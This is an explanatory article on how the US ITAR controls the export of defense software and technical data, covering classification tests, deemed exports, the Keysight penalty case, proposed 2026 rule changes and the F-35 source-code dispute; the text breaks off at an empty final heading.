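# ITAR technology control plans: how US defense software and technical data are shared with foreign parties

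## What US arms-export rules control when software crosses a border

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) are the US State Department's rules on who may receive American weapons, military software and the knowledge needed to build or use them. They cover transfers to foreign governments and companies abroad, and to foreign nationals who work in or visit the United States. A defense contractor usually needs the government's approval before sharing software or its documentation with an allied air force, or with a programmer it has hired on a work visa. Many contractors also keep a technology control plan, a written plan for keeping controlled items and data away from unauthorized people.

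The ITAR is issued under the Arms Export Control Act. Section 38 of the Act lets the President control exports and imports of "defense articles" and "defense services" to further world peace and US security and foreign policy. The President delegated control of exports to the Secretary of State, who delegated its administration to the official who supervises the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC). Part 120 of the ITAR, reproduced in Lexaris' *22 CFR Part 120*, sets out this chain of authority and the basic definitions. Older compliance manuals often cite those definitions under different section numbers because the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022), a rule that took effect in September 2022, reorganized the whole part.

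Officials have wide discretion under the Act. Part 120 classes administering the Act as a foreign affairs function and excludes licensing decisions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that companies ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies in court. State can revoke, suspend or amend a license without notice whenever it judges this advisable. A company that receives an adverse decision has 30 days to ask DDTC to reconsider.

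### The ITAR and the Commerce Department's rules

Most commercial software falls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, rather than the ITAR. According to the State Department (2025), the ITAR covers items on the US Munitions List (USML), and the EAR covers items that are subject neither to the ITAR nor to another agency's exclusive licensing. The EAR's Commerce Control List includes "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, and some less sensitive military items.

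| | ITAR | EAR |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | DDTC, State Department | BIS, Commerce Department |
| List | US Munitions List | Commerce Control List |
| Starting point | Approval before every export, unless an exemption applies | A license only for certain combinations of item, destination, recipient and use |
| Sharing data with a foreign national inside the United States | An export to every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, or now holds permanent residency | An export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency |
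| Help given to foreigners | Defense services of all kinds | Certain activities of US persons, such as those that may aid the spread of weapons of mass destruction |

An item belongs on the Munitions List if it meets the criteria of an entry there or matches the performance of an item that does. The State Department can also add an item that gives "a critical military or intelligence advantage." Under Part 120, an item's intended use after export does not by itself decide whether it is controlled, so targeting software stays under the ITAR even if the buyer wants it for mountain rescue.

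The ITAR is generally stricter than the EAR, but the agencies change their rules separately, so the EAR can sometimes be stricter. On October 1, 2026, State removed Syria from its list of proscribed countries, for which it generally denies approvals, and began reviewing requests case by case. Two weeks later, the law firm Steptoe noted in *Important ITAR Update For Syria* (2026) that BIS had issued no companion rule, so Commerce's anti-terrorism controls on Syria still applied in full. A State license can cover EAR items that the customer will use in or with the defense articles on the same license. Anyone sending other EAR items to Syria still had to meet Commerce's requirements.

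### How the ITAR treats software

A hypothetical company in Ohio writes the program a military drone uses to find and track vehicles, and the drone is on the Munitions List.

The drone is a **defense article**, meaning any item or technical data that State has designated on the list. The term also includes technical data recorded in physical form, so a USB drive that holds the tracking program is a defense article too.

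The program itself normally falls under **technical data**. The current definition, in the eCFR's *Technical data* (the eCFR is the government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations), covers information required to design, make, operate, repair or modify a defense article. It also covers classified information about such articles, information under an invention secrecy order, and software "directly related to defense articles." The Ohio company's code qualifies, as does its engineers' memo explaining how they matched the tracker to the drone's camera.

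Part 120 defines software broadly, covering application programs, operating systems, functional design, logic flow, algorithms, and support software for testing and diagnosis. A detailed diagram of the tracker's logic can therefore count as software before anyone has written code. The definition does not distinguish source code, which people can read and edit, from the compiled program that a machine runs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* guidance does make that distinction for foreign nationals inside the United States, where the rule concerns controlled technology and source code.

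Some defense software is not technical data. Firmware, which includes software programmed into a circuit, counts as part of the equipment that contains it. If the Ohio company built its tracker into a chip in the camera, the code would have the same classification as the camera. A few Munitions List entries also name software directly. For example, Category XI(b) covers electronic systems, equipment and software specially designed for intelligence work on the electromagnetic spectrum, including radio signals.

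The word "software" is in that entry only under a temporary measure. After revising Category XI in 2014, the State Department decided that exporters might read the new wording as excluding certain intelligence-analytics software that it had always meant to control. It temporarily restored the missing words in 2015 and has renewed them ever since. The latest renewal, the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2026), runs to August 30, 2028, when "software" will drop out of the entry again unless the department acts. A company that makes such software may therefore need to check the current notice to confirm that last year's classification still applies.

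The ITAR's definition of technical data excludes general scientific, mathematical or engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities, so a textbook chapter on tracking moving objects is not controlled. It also excludes basic marketing information, such as a brochure stating that the drone can follow a truck, and information in the public domain. Part 120 lists the ways information can enter the public domain, mostly ones from the age of print: bookstores, subscriptions, libraries, patents, open conferences in the United States, and fundamental research at American universities. The list does not include posting on the internet, but release in any form counts once the responsible government agency has approved it.

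On October 1, 2026, the State Department proposed revising the marketing exclusion. Under the proposal, as summarized in Mondaq's *Department Of State Proposes Targeted ITAR And USML Decontrols* (2026), an unclassified description of what software does would not be controlled as long as it did not explain how the software does it. Performance claims would also not be controlled if they revealed no requirements or specifications. Public comments closed on November 30. The existing text governs in the meantime, according to Legal 500's *ITAR Reform In 2026* (2026).

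A **defense service** includes assistance to a foreign person at nearly every stage of a defense article's life, from design through testing and use to destruction. The definition, in eCFR's *Defense service*, also covers military training and the supply of technical data. If an Ohio engineer helps Polish air force programmers connect the tracker to their ground station, the company has furnished a defense service. This is true whether the help is given in the US or abroad, and it can be true even if the engineer hands over no documents or code.

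### When sharing becomes an export

A **foreign person** is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected refugee or asylee. The term also covers foreign companies and governments, and international organizations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) draws much the same line for individuals in its *Deemed Exports FAQs*. At the Ohio company, a programmer with a green card may read the tracker's code as freely as a citizen, but a colleague with only a work visa is a foreign person and needs authorization to read it.

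In the Lexaris text of Part 120, an **export** includes any shipment or transmission of a defense article out of the United States. Sending the tracker to Warsaw over the internet is an export, and so is carrying it there on a laptop, even if an exemption means the traveler doesn't need a license. Performing a defense service for a foreign person is also an export. Giving a foreign embassy in Washington a drive containing the tracker is an export too, even though the drive stays in the city.

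Much of the difficulty with software comes from **release**, the moment technical data reaches someone. CustomsMobile's *Release*, a copy of § 120.56, lists the ways this happens. A foreign person may learn technical data by inspecting a defense article, or may receive it in speech or writing. Release also occurs when someone uses "access information" to let a foreign person see unencrypted data, or to decrypt data outside the United States. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) gives decryption keys, network access codes and passwords as examples of access information.

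A release to a foreign person inside the United States is a **deemed export**, which the law treats as though the data had gone abroad. Suppose the programmer on the work visa is a Canadian citizen who used to be a Chinese citizen. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for its researchers, the ITAR counts former citizenships, so giving this programmer access to the tracker's source code is an export to both Canada and China, and China is a proscribed country. The EAR counts only the most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so if that was Canadian, the release would not be an export to China.

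A company can therefore export software without shipping anything. eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles*, which is Part 125 of the ITAR, requires a license for oral, visual or documentary disclosure of technical data to a foreign person, by whatever means, unless an exemption applies. Emailing the engineers' memo to Warsaw is an export, and so is a phone call in which one of those engineers explains the tracker's logic to a Polish counterpart. A foreign visitor in Ohio who reads the tracker's settings off a monitor has also received technical data, but seeing a screen that reveals nothing technical does not count as a release. The company also needs authorization before it gives a foreign person a password that opens unencrypted technical data.

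Encryption provides a way out for data in transit and in storage. Sending, taking or storing technical data is not an export if all of these conditions hold:

- The data is unclassified.
- Encryption protects it from end to end, from the sender to the intended recipient, and no third party receives the means to decrypt it.
- The encryption meets a federal standard known as FIPS 140-2 or its successors, or is at least comparable in strength to the 128-bit version of the common AES cipher.
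- Nobody sends it from a proscribed country, or intentionally sends it to a person in one or stores it there.

The Ohio company may thus keep an encrypted copy of its tracker on a server in Ireland, as long as the cloud provider has no key. The provision exempts the encrypted transmission, but the data inside remains controlled. The National Law Review warns that a party that uses access information to release the data to an unauthorized foreign person is strictly liable, meaning the government need not prove intent.

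US control continues after the software arrives abroad. A **reexport** takes a defense article from one foreign country to another, as when the Polish air force sends the tracker to a repair contractor in Germany. Showing the tracker's source code to a German citizen in Warsaw is a "deemed" reexport. A **retransfer** stays within the same country but changes the user or the use, as when the air force passes the tracker to the Polish border guard, or starts using it for police surveillance when the license named only military reconnaissance. Foreign parties must get DDTC's approval before any of these transfers unless an exemption applies, even if they have never been to the United States.

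### Who does what

DDTC, the office that companies deal with most, has three parts: one handles licenses, one handles violations and compliance, and one sets policy and decides whether an item belongs on the Munitions List. State decided about 25,000 ITAR licenses worth roughly $200 billion in fiscal year 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *ITAR Sprint Advances General License, Faster Reviews*.

The State Department needs the Pentagon's concurrence to designate a defense article or service. It also consults the Pentagon and the Commerce Department when a company asks which export rules govern a product. For individual license applications, the Pentagon's Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA) assesses the military risk of a transfer and can recommend that DDTC approve it, refuse it or attach conditions.

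The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), also part of the Pentagon, oversees cleared contractors, which are companies the government permits to hold classified information. The eCFR text of Part 125 still uses the agency's former name, the Defense Security Service. DDTC forwards licenses for classified technical data to DCSA, which returns each one when the export is complete or the license expires. A firm that handles only unclassified software may never deal with DCSA, but DDTC still regulates it.

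BIS matters to defense software companies because many of their products, or parts of them, turn out to fall under the EAR. It has no authority over the export of an item that is plainly on the Munitions List.

### The order of the work

A company first classifies its software. If it cannot tell whether the Munitions List applies, it can ask DDTC for a formal determination. The company then works out how much the foreign party needs. A compiled program with an operating manual may be enough, without the source code.

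The company next seeks approval, for which it must already be registered with DDTC. Every US manufacturer of defense articles must register, even if it never exports. The company then applies for a license, or for a technical assistance agreement if it will give a foreign partner continuing help, unless an exemption covers the transfer. After approval, it writes a technology control plan to keep the sharing within the approved terms and decides which foreign employees, its own and its partner's, may see what.

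The last stage comes after delivery, when the State Department can check any ITAR export through its Blue Lantern program. An unfavorable finding about anyone involved in the transaction gives the department grounds to revoke the license or refuse the next one.

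## Deciding which rules govern a piece of software

A defense company normally classifies its own software, and usually no official checks the classification before the first sale. A company that wrongly concludes that its software falls under the EAR can ship it for years without the State Department licenses it needed, and every shipment may count as a separate violation.

### The order of review

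Under the ITAR, a company starts with the general characteristics of its item, which should lead it to a category of the Munitions List, and then tries to match the item's specific features and functions to an entry in that category (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022). The Ohio company would go to Category VIII, which covers aircraft, find its drone, and look for the paragraph that covers the drone's software.

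Some entries are enumerated, meaning they name or describe the item itself. Category XIII(b)(3), for example, covers military or intelligence software for breaking codes. Other entries are catch-alls, which cover unnamed items that were "specially designed" for a listed purpose or product. If an item fits both an enumerated entry and a catch-all, the company uses the enumerated one.

The exact entry matters even when the ITAR clearly applies, because an asterisk beside an entry marks "significant military equipment", which requires extra paperwork at the licensing stage. According to CustomsMobile, the label also covers technical data directly related to making such equipment.

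Under BIS's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 774*, an exporter needs to consult the Commerce Control List only if its item fits no entry on the Munitions List, not even a catch-all. Software that is subject to the EAR but appears on neither list is "EAR99", the lowest level of control, and often needs no license.

The case of Torrey Pines Logic, a maker of thermal imagers, shows the risk of seeking a BIS classification before ruling out the Munitions List. According to *Five Lessons From DDTC's Most Recent Consent Agreement* (Kyle, 2022), a sister company asked BIS to classify the imagers in January 2015, and BIS gave one model an EAR number. Torrey Pines then exported units from that family to several countries without authorization. In April 2015, BIS declined to grant a license for Switzerland because the imagers might fall under the ITAR, and in August 2016 DDTC decided that they did. The BIS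 classification was no defense. BIS warns exporters not to cite its classifications as evidence that the government has found an item subject to the EAR, because it assumes that the applicant has already ruled out the Munitions List.

### The "specially designed" test

eCFR's *Specially designed* defines the term broadly and then excludes some items. The definition covers software that, as a result of development, has properties "peculiarly responsible" for achieving the performance or function described in a Munitions List entry. It also covers any software "for use in or with a defense article," so a program that displays weather reports in the drone's control station would qualify on that ground alone.

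Five exceptions, known as releases, narrow the result. Suppose the Ohio company also sells a program that sorts radio signals, and a customer wants it for a listening post. Category XI(b), the entry for electronic intelligence software, uses the "specially designed" test, so the company would check each release:

| Release | Condition | How the signal sorter might qualify |
|---|---|---|
| (b)(1) | DDTC has formally determined that the EAR applies | The company asked, and holds DDTC's answer |
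| (b)(2) | The item is a screw, spring, wire or similar basic hardware | It cannot |
| (b)(3) | It matches, in function, performance, form and fit, an item used with a product that has reached production and that the Munitions List does not enumerate | The same sorter already runs in a commercial interference detector |
| (b)(4) | Its developers knew it would serve both products on the list and products off it | The original plan named listening posts and phone companies |
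| (b)(5) | Its developers had no particular product, or type of product, in mind | The team wrote it as a general signal-processing tool |

The last two releases depend on what the developers knew, and the company must prove it with documents from the time of development, such as contracts, marketing plans or design papers. An engineer's recollection is not enough. If the company wrote the sorter for an intelligence agency and found civilian buyers five years later, those sales would not satisfy either release. A development team also cannot make a program "general purpose" by deliberately not asking who will use it, because under the definition, willful avoidance of the facts is evidence of knowledge.

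A release does not override a separate enumerated entry that covers the same item, according to Legal 500. In Lexaris' text of Part 120, the releases apply where an entry uses "specially designed" as a criterion, but much defense software falls under paragraphs that use a different criterion.

### "Directly related" software

Most software subject to the ITAR is controlled under paragraphs that cover technical data "directly related" to a defense article, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Lessons for Exporters from DDTC's ITAR Consent Agreement with Keysight Technologies*. The law firm notes that the ITAR does not define "directly related," although exporters often have to work out how it applies.

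The Ohio company's tracker is clearly "directly related" to the drone, because the drone uses it to do its job. A program that schedules the drone crew's vacations presumably is not. A route planner that the company sells to both the air force and crop-dusting firms is harder to classify. If it were a component under a "specially designed" catch-all, the company could try to use the (b)(4) release, supported by its own design records. "Directly related" has no such list of exceptions, so the company has to argue about how closely the planner is connected to the drone. The same uncertainty applies to newer kinds of software, including AI model weights, the trained numbers that make a model work.

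### Information the ITAR leaves out

Some information is exempt from control even if it closely relates to a defense article. Of these exclusions, software developers are most likely to misread the one for the public domain, because it seems to let them release their code from the rules by publishing it. DDTC rejects that reading. Miller & Chevalier cite its 2015 statement that nobody may make technical data public without authorization, and its view that doing so is a violation. The State Department similarly argued in court against Defense Distributed, a group that had posted files for 3D-printed guns, that putting controlled files online for foreigners to download is an export. The Ohio company therefore cannot remove its tracker from ITAR control by uploading the source code to a public website.

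The ITAR's definition of the public domain, now § 120.34, includes fundamental research, which means basic or applied research in science and engineering, at an accredited American institution of higher learning, whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. A university loses this exclusion if it accepts restrictions on publication or takes government money that comes with specific controls on who may see the results. If the Ohio company pays a university laboratory to improve its tracker and the contract lets the company veto any paper, the laboratory can no longer rely on the exclusion. The exclusion never covered the company's own engineers, because they do not work at a university.

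The exclusion for basic marketing information also covers general system descriptions. The current text is unclear about how much detail a salesperson may add on the drone's accuracy or range before a description becomes technical data.

### Asking the State Department

A company that cannot settle the question itself can file a commodity jurisdiction (CJ) request. eCFR's *Commodity jurisdiction* allows these requests when "doubt exists" about whether the Munitions List covers an article or service. A company may also request that State reconsider an item already on the list, though State must give Congress at least 30 days' notice before removing anything. The applicant submits Form DS-4076 electronically, and DDTC makes the determination, according to eCFR's *Commodity jurisdiction determination requests*.

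An answer in the company's favor takes the item out of the ITAR until State changes the list or issues a later determination. A company that gets the opposite answer can appeal. Under the older version of the rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Commodity jurisdiction*, the company appeals first to the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Defense Trade Controls, who replies within 30 days, and can then appeal to the Assistant Secretary for Political-Military Affairs. Miller & Chevalier advise caution, because an appeal that reaffirms DDTC's view can leave the company worse off.

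A request can take months, and the company has to decide what to do with its orders in the meantime. DDTC used to state on its website that a company had to register and get approval before exporting an item under review. It withdrew that statement in 2018, and the form's instructions now "strongly" encourage applicants to treat the item as subject to the ITAR. A company may therefore keep selling under the EAR while it waits, but if DDTC decides that the ITAR applies, the sales made during the review were violations too. Torrey Pines' request took 16 months, which is a long time for a small company to hold back a product when doing so is only recommended.

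### Keysight's radar-testing software

Keysight Technologies, an American maker of electronic test equipment, was wrong about which rules governed its program Signal Studio for Multi-Emitter Scenario Generation. Keysight (2015) announced the program, which was not a weapon and did not run on one, as a tool for aerospace and defense engineers. An engineer used it to compose the overlapping pulses that many transmitters would produce at once, then loaded them into a signal generator to test systems for electronic countermeasures. Wilson Sonsini described the program as simulating electronic warfare threats to test radar equipment.

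According to Miller & Chevalier, Keysight had classified the program as EAR99. Wilson Sonsini says Keysight believed that the EAR controlled the program only minimally, for anti-terrorism reasons. On either account, Keysight thought it was selling something close to ordinary commercial software. Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Fines California Company $6.6 Million for ITAR Export Violations* (2021) reports that Keysight later told DDTC it had acted on a "good faith but misguided belief".

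In November 2017, DDTC's policy office told Keysight that the ITAR might cover the program and recommended a CJ request. Keysight filed one in January 2018 but still thought its own classification was right and kept exporting. In April, DDTC found that Category XI(a)(11) of the Munitions List covers test sets for electronic warfare, and that the program was directly related to them, which put it under Category XI(d). Keysight stopped the unlicensed exports and disclosed its past sales the next month. It appealed in August 2018, and DDTC affirmed the decision in January 2019.

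The determination also covered sales that Keysight had made long before anyone questioned the software's classification. DDTC alleged 24 violations between December 2015 and April 2018. Fifteen involved exports to China or Russia, and DDTC concluded that these had harmed national security. China was already a proscribed country, and State had restricted licenses for Russia since 2014.

Eight of the 24 exports took place while DDTC was reviewing the request. DDTC treated them as an aggravating factor, along with the fact that the government, rather than Keysight, had spotted the problem. If Keysight had paused sales during the review, which lasted about three months, it would have lost one quarter's revenue from the program but avoided a third of the charges.

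Keysight settled in August 2021 without admitting or denying the allegations. DDTC suspended $2.5 million of the $6.6 million penalty for Keysight to spend on compliance. Miller & Chevalier put the maximum penalty for 24 violations at about $28.7 million and attribute much of the difference to Keysight's cooperation. The settlement also gave Keysight 12 months to verify the classification of all its products, including software and technical data, which can uncover more errors. Classification errors were also part of DDTC's later case against RTX, a far larger contractor.

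Keysight had offered trial versions of the program for download on its website, and DDTC considered those versions subject to the ITAR too. Under DDTC's view of public release, the posting alone could have been a violation. DDTC mentioned the downloads in its charging letter but did not allege a separate offense, so the case gives other companies little guidance on how DDTC would treat a program that someone posts by mistake.

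### What the October 2026 proposal would change

The State Department's proposed rule of October 1, 2026 (91 FR 62361) would mostly remove hardware from the Munitions List, including most radar altimeters and many submarine parts. It would affect software and technical data mainly through definitions.

One proposed change would reword the exclusion for marketing information and system descriptions and move it to a new § 120.35. National Law Review suggests that companies might be able to use high-level descriptions more. But *DDTC Publishes ITAR Omnibus Amendments Proposed Rule* (Legal 500, 2026) reports that the State Department intends no change in scope, so a company that now keeps a description out of its brochures should be cautious about relying on the new text to add it.

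The proposal would also add two releases to the "specially designed" test. Release (b)(8) covers items such as knobs, hinges and passenger seats, so it is not relevant to software. Release (b)(7) concerns items that become subject to the ITAR years after their development because of where someone else installs them. Mondaq (2026) gives State's example of a component built for an electronic support system and subject to the EAR. If a manufacturer later puts the same component into a system for a naval submarine, the submarine category's catch-all can bring it under the ITAR. The new release would prevent this if the Munitions List did not describe the component in its first year after development and its form stayed the same or equivalent. The company would need development records to prove it. Legal 500 describes the release as one for a "part or component", so it is doubtful whether a stand-alone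 program could qualify.

A question that State put to the public may matter more to software developers. Arnold & Porter's *Department Of State Proposes Slate Of Revisions To The ITAR* (2026) reports that the department asked whether to remove the word "software" from parts of the "specially designed" analysis. If State removed the word from the clause on items "for use in or with" a defense article, the weather display in the drone's control station would no longer count as specially designed merely because it is used there. If State removed it from the releases instead, developers would lose their main ways to keep software out of a catch-all control. Neither change alone would settle the meaning of "directly related", the phrase on which Keysight's case depended.

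New definitions of "development" and "production" could also affect anyone who updates code regularly. Development would end when the company approves a design for full-rate production or the equivalent. Arnold & Porter explain that better reliability, lower cost and "feature enhancements" would not restart it, but a change in function or performance capability would. That distinction may be hard to make in software. If the Ohio company updated its tracker to follow boats as well as trucks, the company might call this a new feature, while DDTC might call it a new function. If DDTC were right, the updated program would be back in development, and the company would need new records of what its developers knew and intended.

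None of this is law yet. Comments closed on November 30, 2026, and that day the law firm Benesch's *ITAR Proposed Changes* (2026) still described the changes as proposed. National Law Review estimates that a final rule will come in late 2027 to 2028, or in 2029 if State revises the text heavily, but stresses that these dates are only illustrative. The department may move faster. It drafted 12 regulatory actions in a 90-day "sprint" that ended on October 28, according to ExecutiveGov, and had published eight of them by November.

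## Deciding how much of the software to release

Once the Ohio company knows that the ITAR covers its tracker, it has to decide what to give the Polish air force. It could deliver only a compiled program that runs on the drone, or it could also hand over the source code with all of its engineers' comments. The company decides this before it applies for a license, because DDTC approves only what the application describes.

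The options differ in how much the partner can do without American help, and in how much the United States could later undo:

| What the partner gets | What it can do alone | What it can learn | What the United States cannot take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled program (executable code) | Run it and change its settings | How the program behaves, and some of its logic through reverse engineering | The delivered copy, though it can withhold fixes and updates |
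| Export version with fewer functions | Run the remaining functions | Little about functions the developer deleted, more about any it only switched off | The reduced copy |
| Files the partner can program, such as a library of enemy radars | Adapt the system to local threats | What data the program uses and how it responds | The editing tools, and the partner's skill with them |
| Interface documents | Connect its own equipment or software | What enters and leaves the program | Knowledge of the interface, until a new version changes it |
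| Source code | Repair, alter and rebuild the program | The algorithms and their weaknesses | The design knowledge, and the ability to carry on without American help |

Compiling a program removes most of the names and comments that explain it. Engineers can work backward from the compiled tracker, but the work is slow and leaves gaps. Anyone who has the source code can read how the tracker distinguishes a tank from a truck, and can work out how to disguise a tank. Even with the source code, the Polish air force would not be independent unless it also had the tools that build the program, equipment to test it and people who understand it.

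A sale can combine several of these forms. The Ohio company might supply the compiled tracker, an editable file of vehicle types and a document describing how the tracker connects to a ground station. Polish crews could then add a new Russian vehicle to the file themselves, but they would need the company to fix a bug in the tracker.

That need gives the United States continuing influence. Under § 125.4 of the ITAR (reproduced by FindLaw), a company that had approval to export technical data may send the same recipient another copy without new approval. The same applies to a revised copy only if the changes are purely editorial. A tracker update that adds boats would need separate authorization unless the original approval covered it.

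An export version can be as capable as the American one. In March 2026 the Pentagon notified Congress of a proposed $4.5 billion sale of a missile-defense radar to the United Arab Emirates. The notice (Federal Register, 2026) describes a "software defined" family of radars with a Middle East variant, which will contain software technology from the American versions so that it can handle every threat the Emirates face. The notice does not list any functions removed from that variant.

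### Who has to agree

The company can propose a form of release, but the Pentagon has its own rules on what foreign governments may learn. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), which manages government-to-government arms sales, outlines them in *Technology Transfer and Disclosure*, a chapter of its sales manual. The main one is the National Disclosure Policy (NDP-1), which governs classified military information. Officials may share such information only when there is "a clearly defined benefit to the United States."

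A disclosure officer from the part of the Pentagon that produced the information judges each proposal to release it. The official who classified the information must also consent in writing, unless it is already marked as releasable to the recipient country. The foreign government must have signed an agreement to protect the information. If the policy does not allow a release, an interagency committee usually decides whether to make an exception, and only the secretary and deputy secretary of defense can grant one on their own. The directive with the detailed criteria is not public, so a foreign buyer cannot look up what it is eligible to receive.

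The Ohio tracker is unclassified, so NDP-1 would not apply to its code. It could still apply to the sale, since DSCA notes that operating or maintaining unclassified hardware may involve classified information. Under the manual, officials must also avoid creating "false impressions" that classified material will be available. They need advance authorization for any proposal that would eventually lead to its disclosure, even if they want to provide only an unclassified price estimate. Otherwise a partner might commit money to a system expecting data it will never receive.

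For advanced systems, US officials can start the review before the buyer makes a formal request. They must report whether the country wants changes from the standard US configuration, whether it can safeguard the item, and whether it has defense trade with potential US adversaries. They must also report whether foreign suppliers offer something comparable. If a comparable item is available, a refusal may protect very little.

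Releasing a programmable file and releasing the data that goes into it are separate decisions. For electronic warfare systems, DSCA distinguishes between direct and indirect release of American intelligence data. Direct release provides the data for reprogramming in the buyer's country, while under indirect release the buyer pays a US military service to support the reprogramming. A buyer may therefore have the tools to edit a threat library but lack the American intelligence it wants to add.

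### How the government describes the harm

Notices to Congress about large arms sales include an annex on the "sensitivity of technology." In the annex for the Emirati radar, the Pentagon warns that a technologically advanced adversary who learned about the specific hardware and software could "develop countermeasures that might reduce system effectiveness" or build a similar or more advanced system.

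The same warning appears in DSCA's *Arms Sales Notification* (2026) for a $160 million sale to Britain of equipment that jams heat-seeking missiles with a laser, and in DSCA's *Arms Sales Notification* (2026) for 1,500 rocket guidance kits for the Emirates, which the agency describes as part of a "relatively low-cost weapon." The warning recurs because DSCA suggests the wording in a template, though it instructs staff to delete any statement that is untrue. The annexes are therefore good evidence of the two harms the government generally worries about, countermeasures and copying, but poor evidence of how much damage the loss of a particular program would do.

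Each of the three annexes also states that the buyer can protect the technology to substantially the same degree as the US government does. None describes a buyer's ability to modify its own weapons as a harm.

### Anti-tamper protection

The Pentagon also tries to protect software after it leaves US possession. It first identifies "critical program information", the elements of a system that give US forces a technical advantage, which can include software algorithms. Engineers then design anti-tamper protection for those elements. *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), a Department of Defense directive last changed in 2020, defines anti-tamper as engineering to "prevent or delay" exploitation in order to hinder countermeasures, unintended technology transfer and alterations based on reverse engineering. For example, a designer might encrypt the stored program and have the device erase the key if someone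 opens the case.

The directive covers both government-to-government and commercial sales. In a government-to-government sale, the Pentagon's anti-tamper office must approve the protection plan in writing before DSCA receives the package for Congress. Before any hardware leaves the country, the protection must pass testing and the office must approve it again.

Buyers may learn only that anti-tamper protection could be present. A standard contract note in DSCA's *Foreign Military Sales* says that the US government may add it, and that it will not affect operations, maintenance or logistics if buyers follow the technical documentation. The note gives no such assurance to a partner that opens a unit to attempt its own repair. Under the treaty exemption for Britain in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), an exporter always needs DDTC's prior written approval to send an article that reveals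 the existence of anti-tamper measures made at the US government's direction.

### Where the ITAR treats source code more strictly

The ITAR's definition of software covers both source code and compiled programs, but some of its exemptions exclude source code. One of these exemptions lets American companies maintain equipment, or teach maintenance, for NATO countries, Australia, Japan and Sweden without a technical assistance agreement. The exemption, as given in CustomsMobile's *Exemptions for training and military service*, covers only unclassified equipment that those governments or NATO own and operate, and excludes upgrades that improve performance. The supporting data must not include source code or documentation on the design or details of the software. If no other exclusion applied, an Ohio engineer could teach Polish technicians to test the tracker and replace a faulty copy, but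 could not use the source code to explain the fault.

The ITAR also treats source code and compiled programs differently in a chart of items that exporters cannot send under its exemptions for Canada or its treaty exemptions for Australia and Britain. In the copy from CustomsMobile, ten rows exclude source code from the two treaty exemptions, including source code for aircraft, warships, missiles and military electronics. The aircraft row would exclude the tracker's source code but not the compiled program, although a separate row on target recognition for groups of autonomous drones might exclude both.

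None of the ten rows applies to Canada, but this doesn't help the Ohio company, because other rows exclude military aircraft and their technical data from the Canadian exemption altogether. The newer exemption for Australia and Britain, which the next section covers, has no general source-code exclusion, because the State Department dropped the one it had proposed.

The ITAR lets companies share some technical data with nationals of certain allied countries, without a license, to answer a Pentagon request for bids. FindLaw's copy of the rule excludes "design methodology" from this exemption, which includes the reasons behind a particular design decision. The exclusion applies whatever form the explanation takes, so it also covers source code comments, where programmers often record such reasons.

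### The F-35 dispute

The longest public argument over these choices concerns the F-35, a Lockheed Martin stealth fighter that several allied countries helped pay to develop. StrategyPage's *F-35 Tries To Keep Its Secrets* (2009) put the jet's source code at about 8 million lines.

Britain, the Joint Strike Fighter program's largest foreign contributor and only top-level partner, asked for access to the source code. The United States refused to share even individual modules, according to *Joint Strike Fighter Systems*, an analysis of the program's software. Britain threatened to withdraw and eventually obtained an agreement, but not the code. In November 2009 a senior program official told Reuters that the United States did not intend to release the code to any partner or buyer, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported at the time.

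Instead of releasing the source code, the United States offered to have American programmers produce custom versions for foreign users, StrategyPage reported. The programmers would work at least as fast as the users' own staff could have with the source code, and at the same price. This addressed speed and cost, but not a government's fear that the United States might one day decline a request.

#### Mission data laboratories

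The partners did get some control over mission data files, the libraries that the jet's radar and electronic-warfare sensors use to label signals as friendly, hostile or unknown. USNI News' *Foreign F-35 Partners Allowed More Freedom to Customize Fighter Software* reported that foreign air forces would be able to customize this data, which they can do without changing the program that reads it.

Australia, Canada and Britain share a laboratory that writes and tests these files. Jennings (2023) reported in *Janes*, a defense publication, that the laboratory lets the three countries quickly reprogram mission data for national missions, and that the Pentagon had hired Lockheed Martin to bring the laboratory to full operating capability for the jet's Block 4 upgrade. Norway and Italy set up another laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida to manage their data separately from the US military,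 according to Insinna (2019), in *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here's why they didn't*.

Defense-Aerospace's *US Software Stranglehold Threatens F-35 Foreign Operations* argues that this independence is slight. The Pentagon decided to keep all the laboratories in the United States, and Americans make up half the staff. If a partner's jet detects an unfamiliar radar in Estonia, the partner has to send the recording to the United States and wait in a queue for an updated file. A lack of test equipment also caused delays. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, found that the laboratory serving American forces could not test mission data fully under realistic conditions with the equipment it had. A laboratory in Europe would have needed the same additional equipment.

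Partners also worried about the information their jets sent back to the United States. They considered the ability to inspect and control data entering and leaving their countries critical to their cybersecurity, according to Military Times' *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here's why they didn't* (2019). Italy worked on its own filter for sensitive data, and the program awarded a $26 million contract for managing each country's "sovereign data."

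#### Israel's arrangement

Israel negotiated more control over its F-35s than any other country. Fakti's *Computer brain! F-35 software can be jailbroken like an iPhone*, citing the defense site *The War Zone*, reports that Israel is the only country with the right to install its own software on its jets. Israel can also operate them outside the American logistics network that delivers updates to nearly all other F-35s, and can do major overhauls itself.

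Even Israel does not have the source code. Soha's *“Mất lòng nhau”... F-35 bị lộ "bí mật chí mạng"*, an article from a Vietnamese news site, reports that Israel adds its programs on top of the American software without changing it, and that the United States has repeatedly refused its requests for deeper access. In practice the arrangement resembles a very generous version of the interface option. Israel can add functions, but it still needs the Americans to fix faults in the American code.

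#### The arguments in 2025 and 2026

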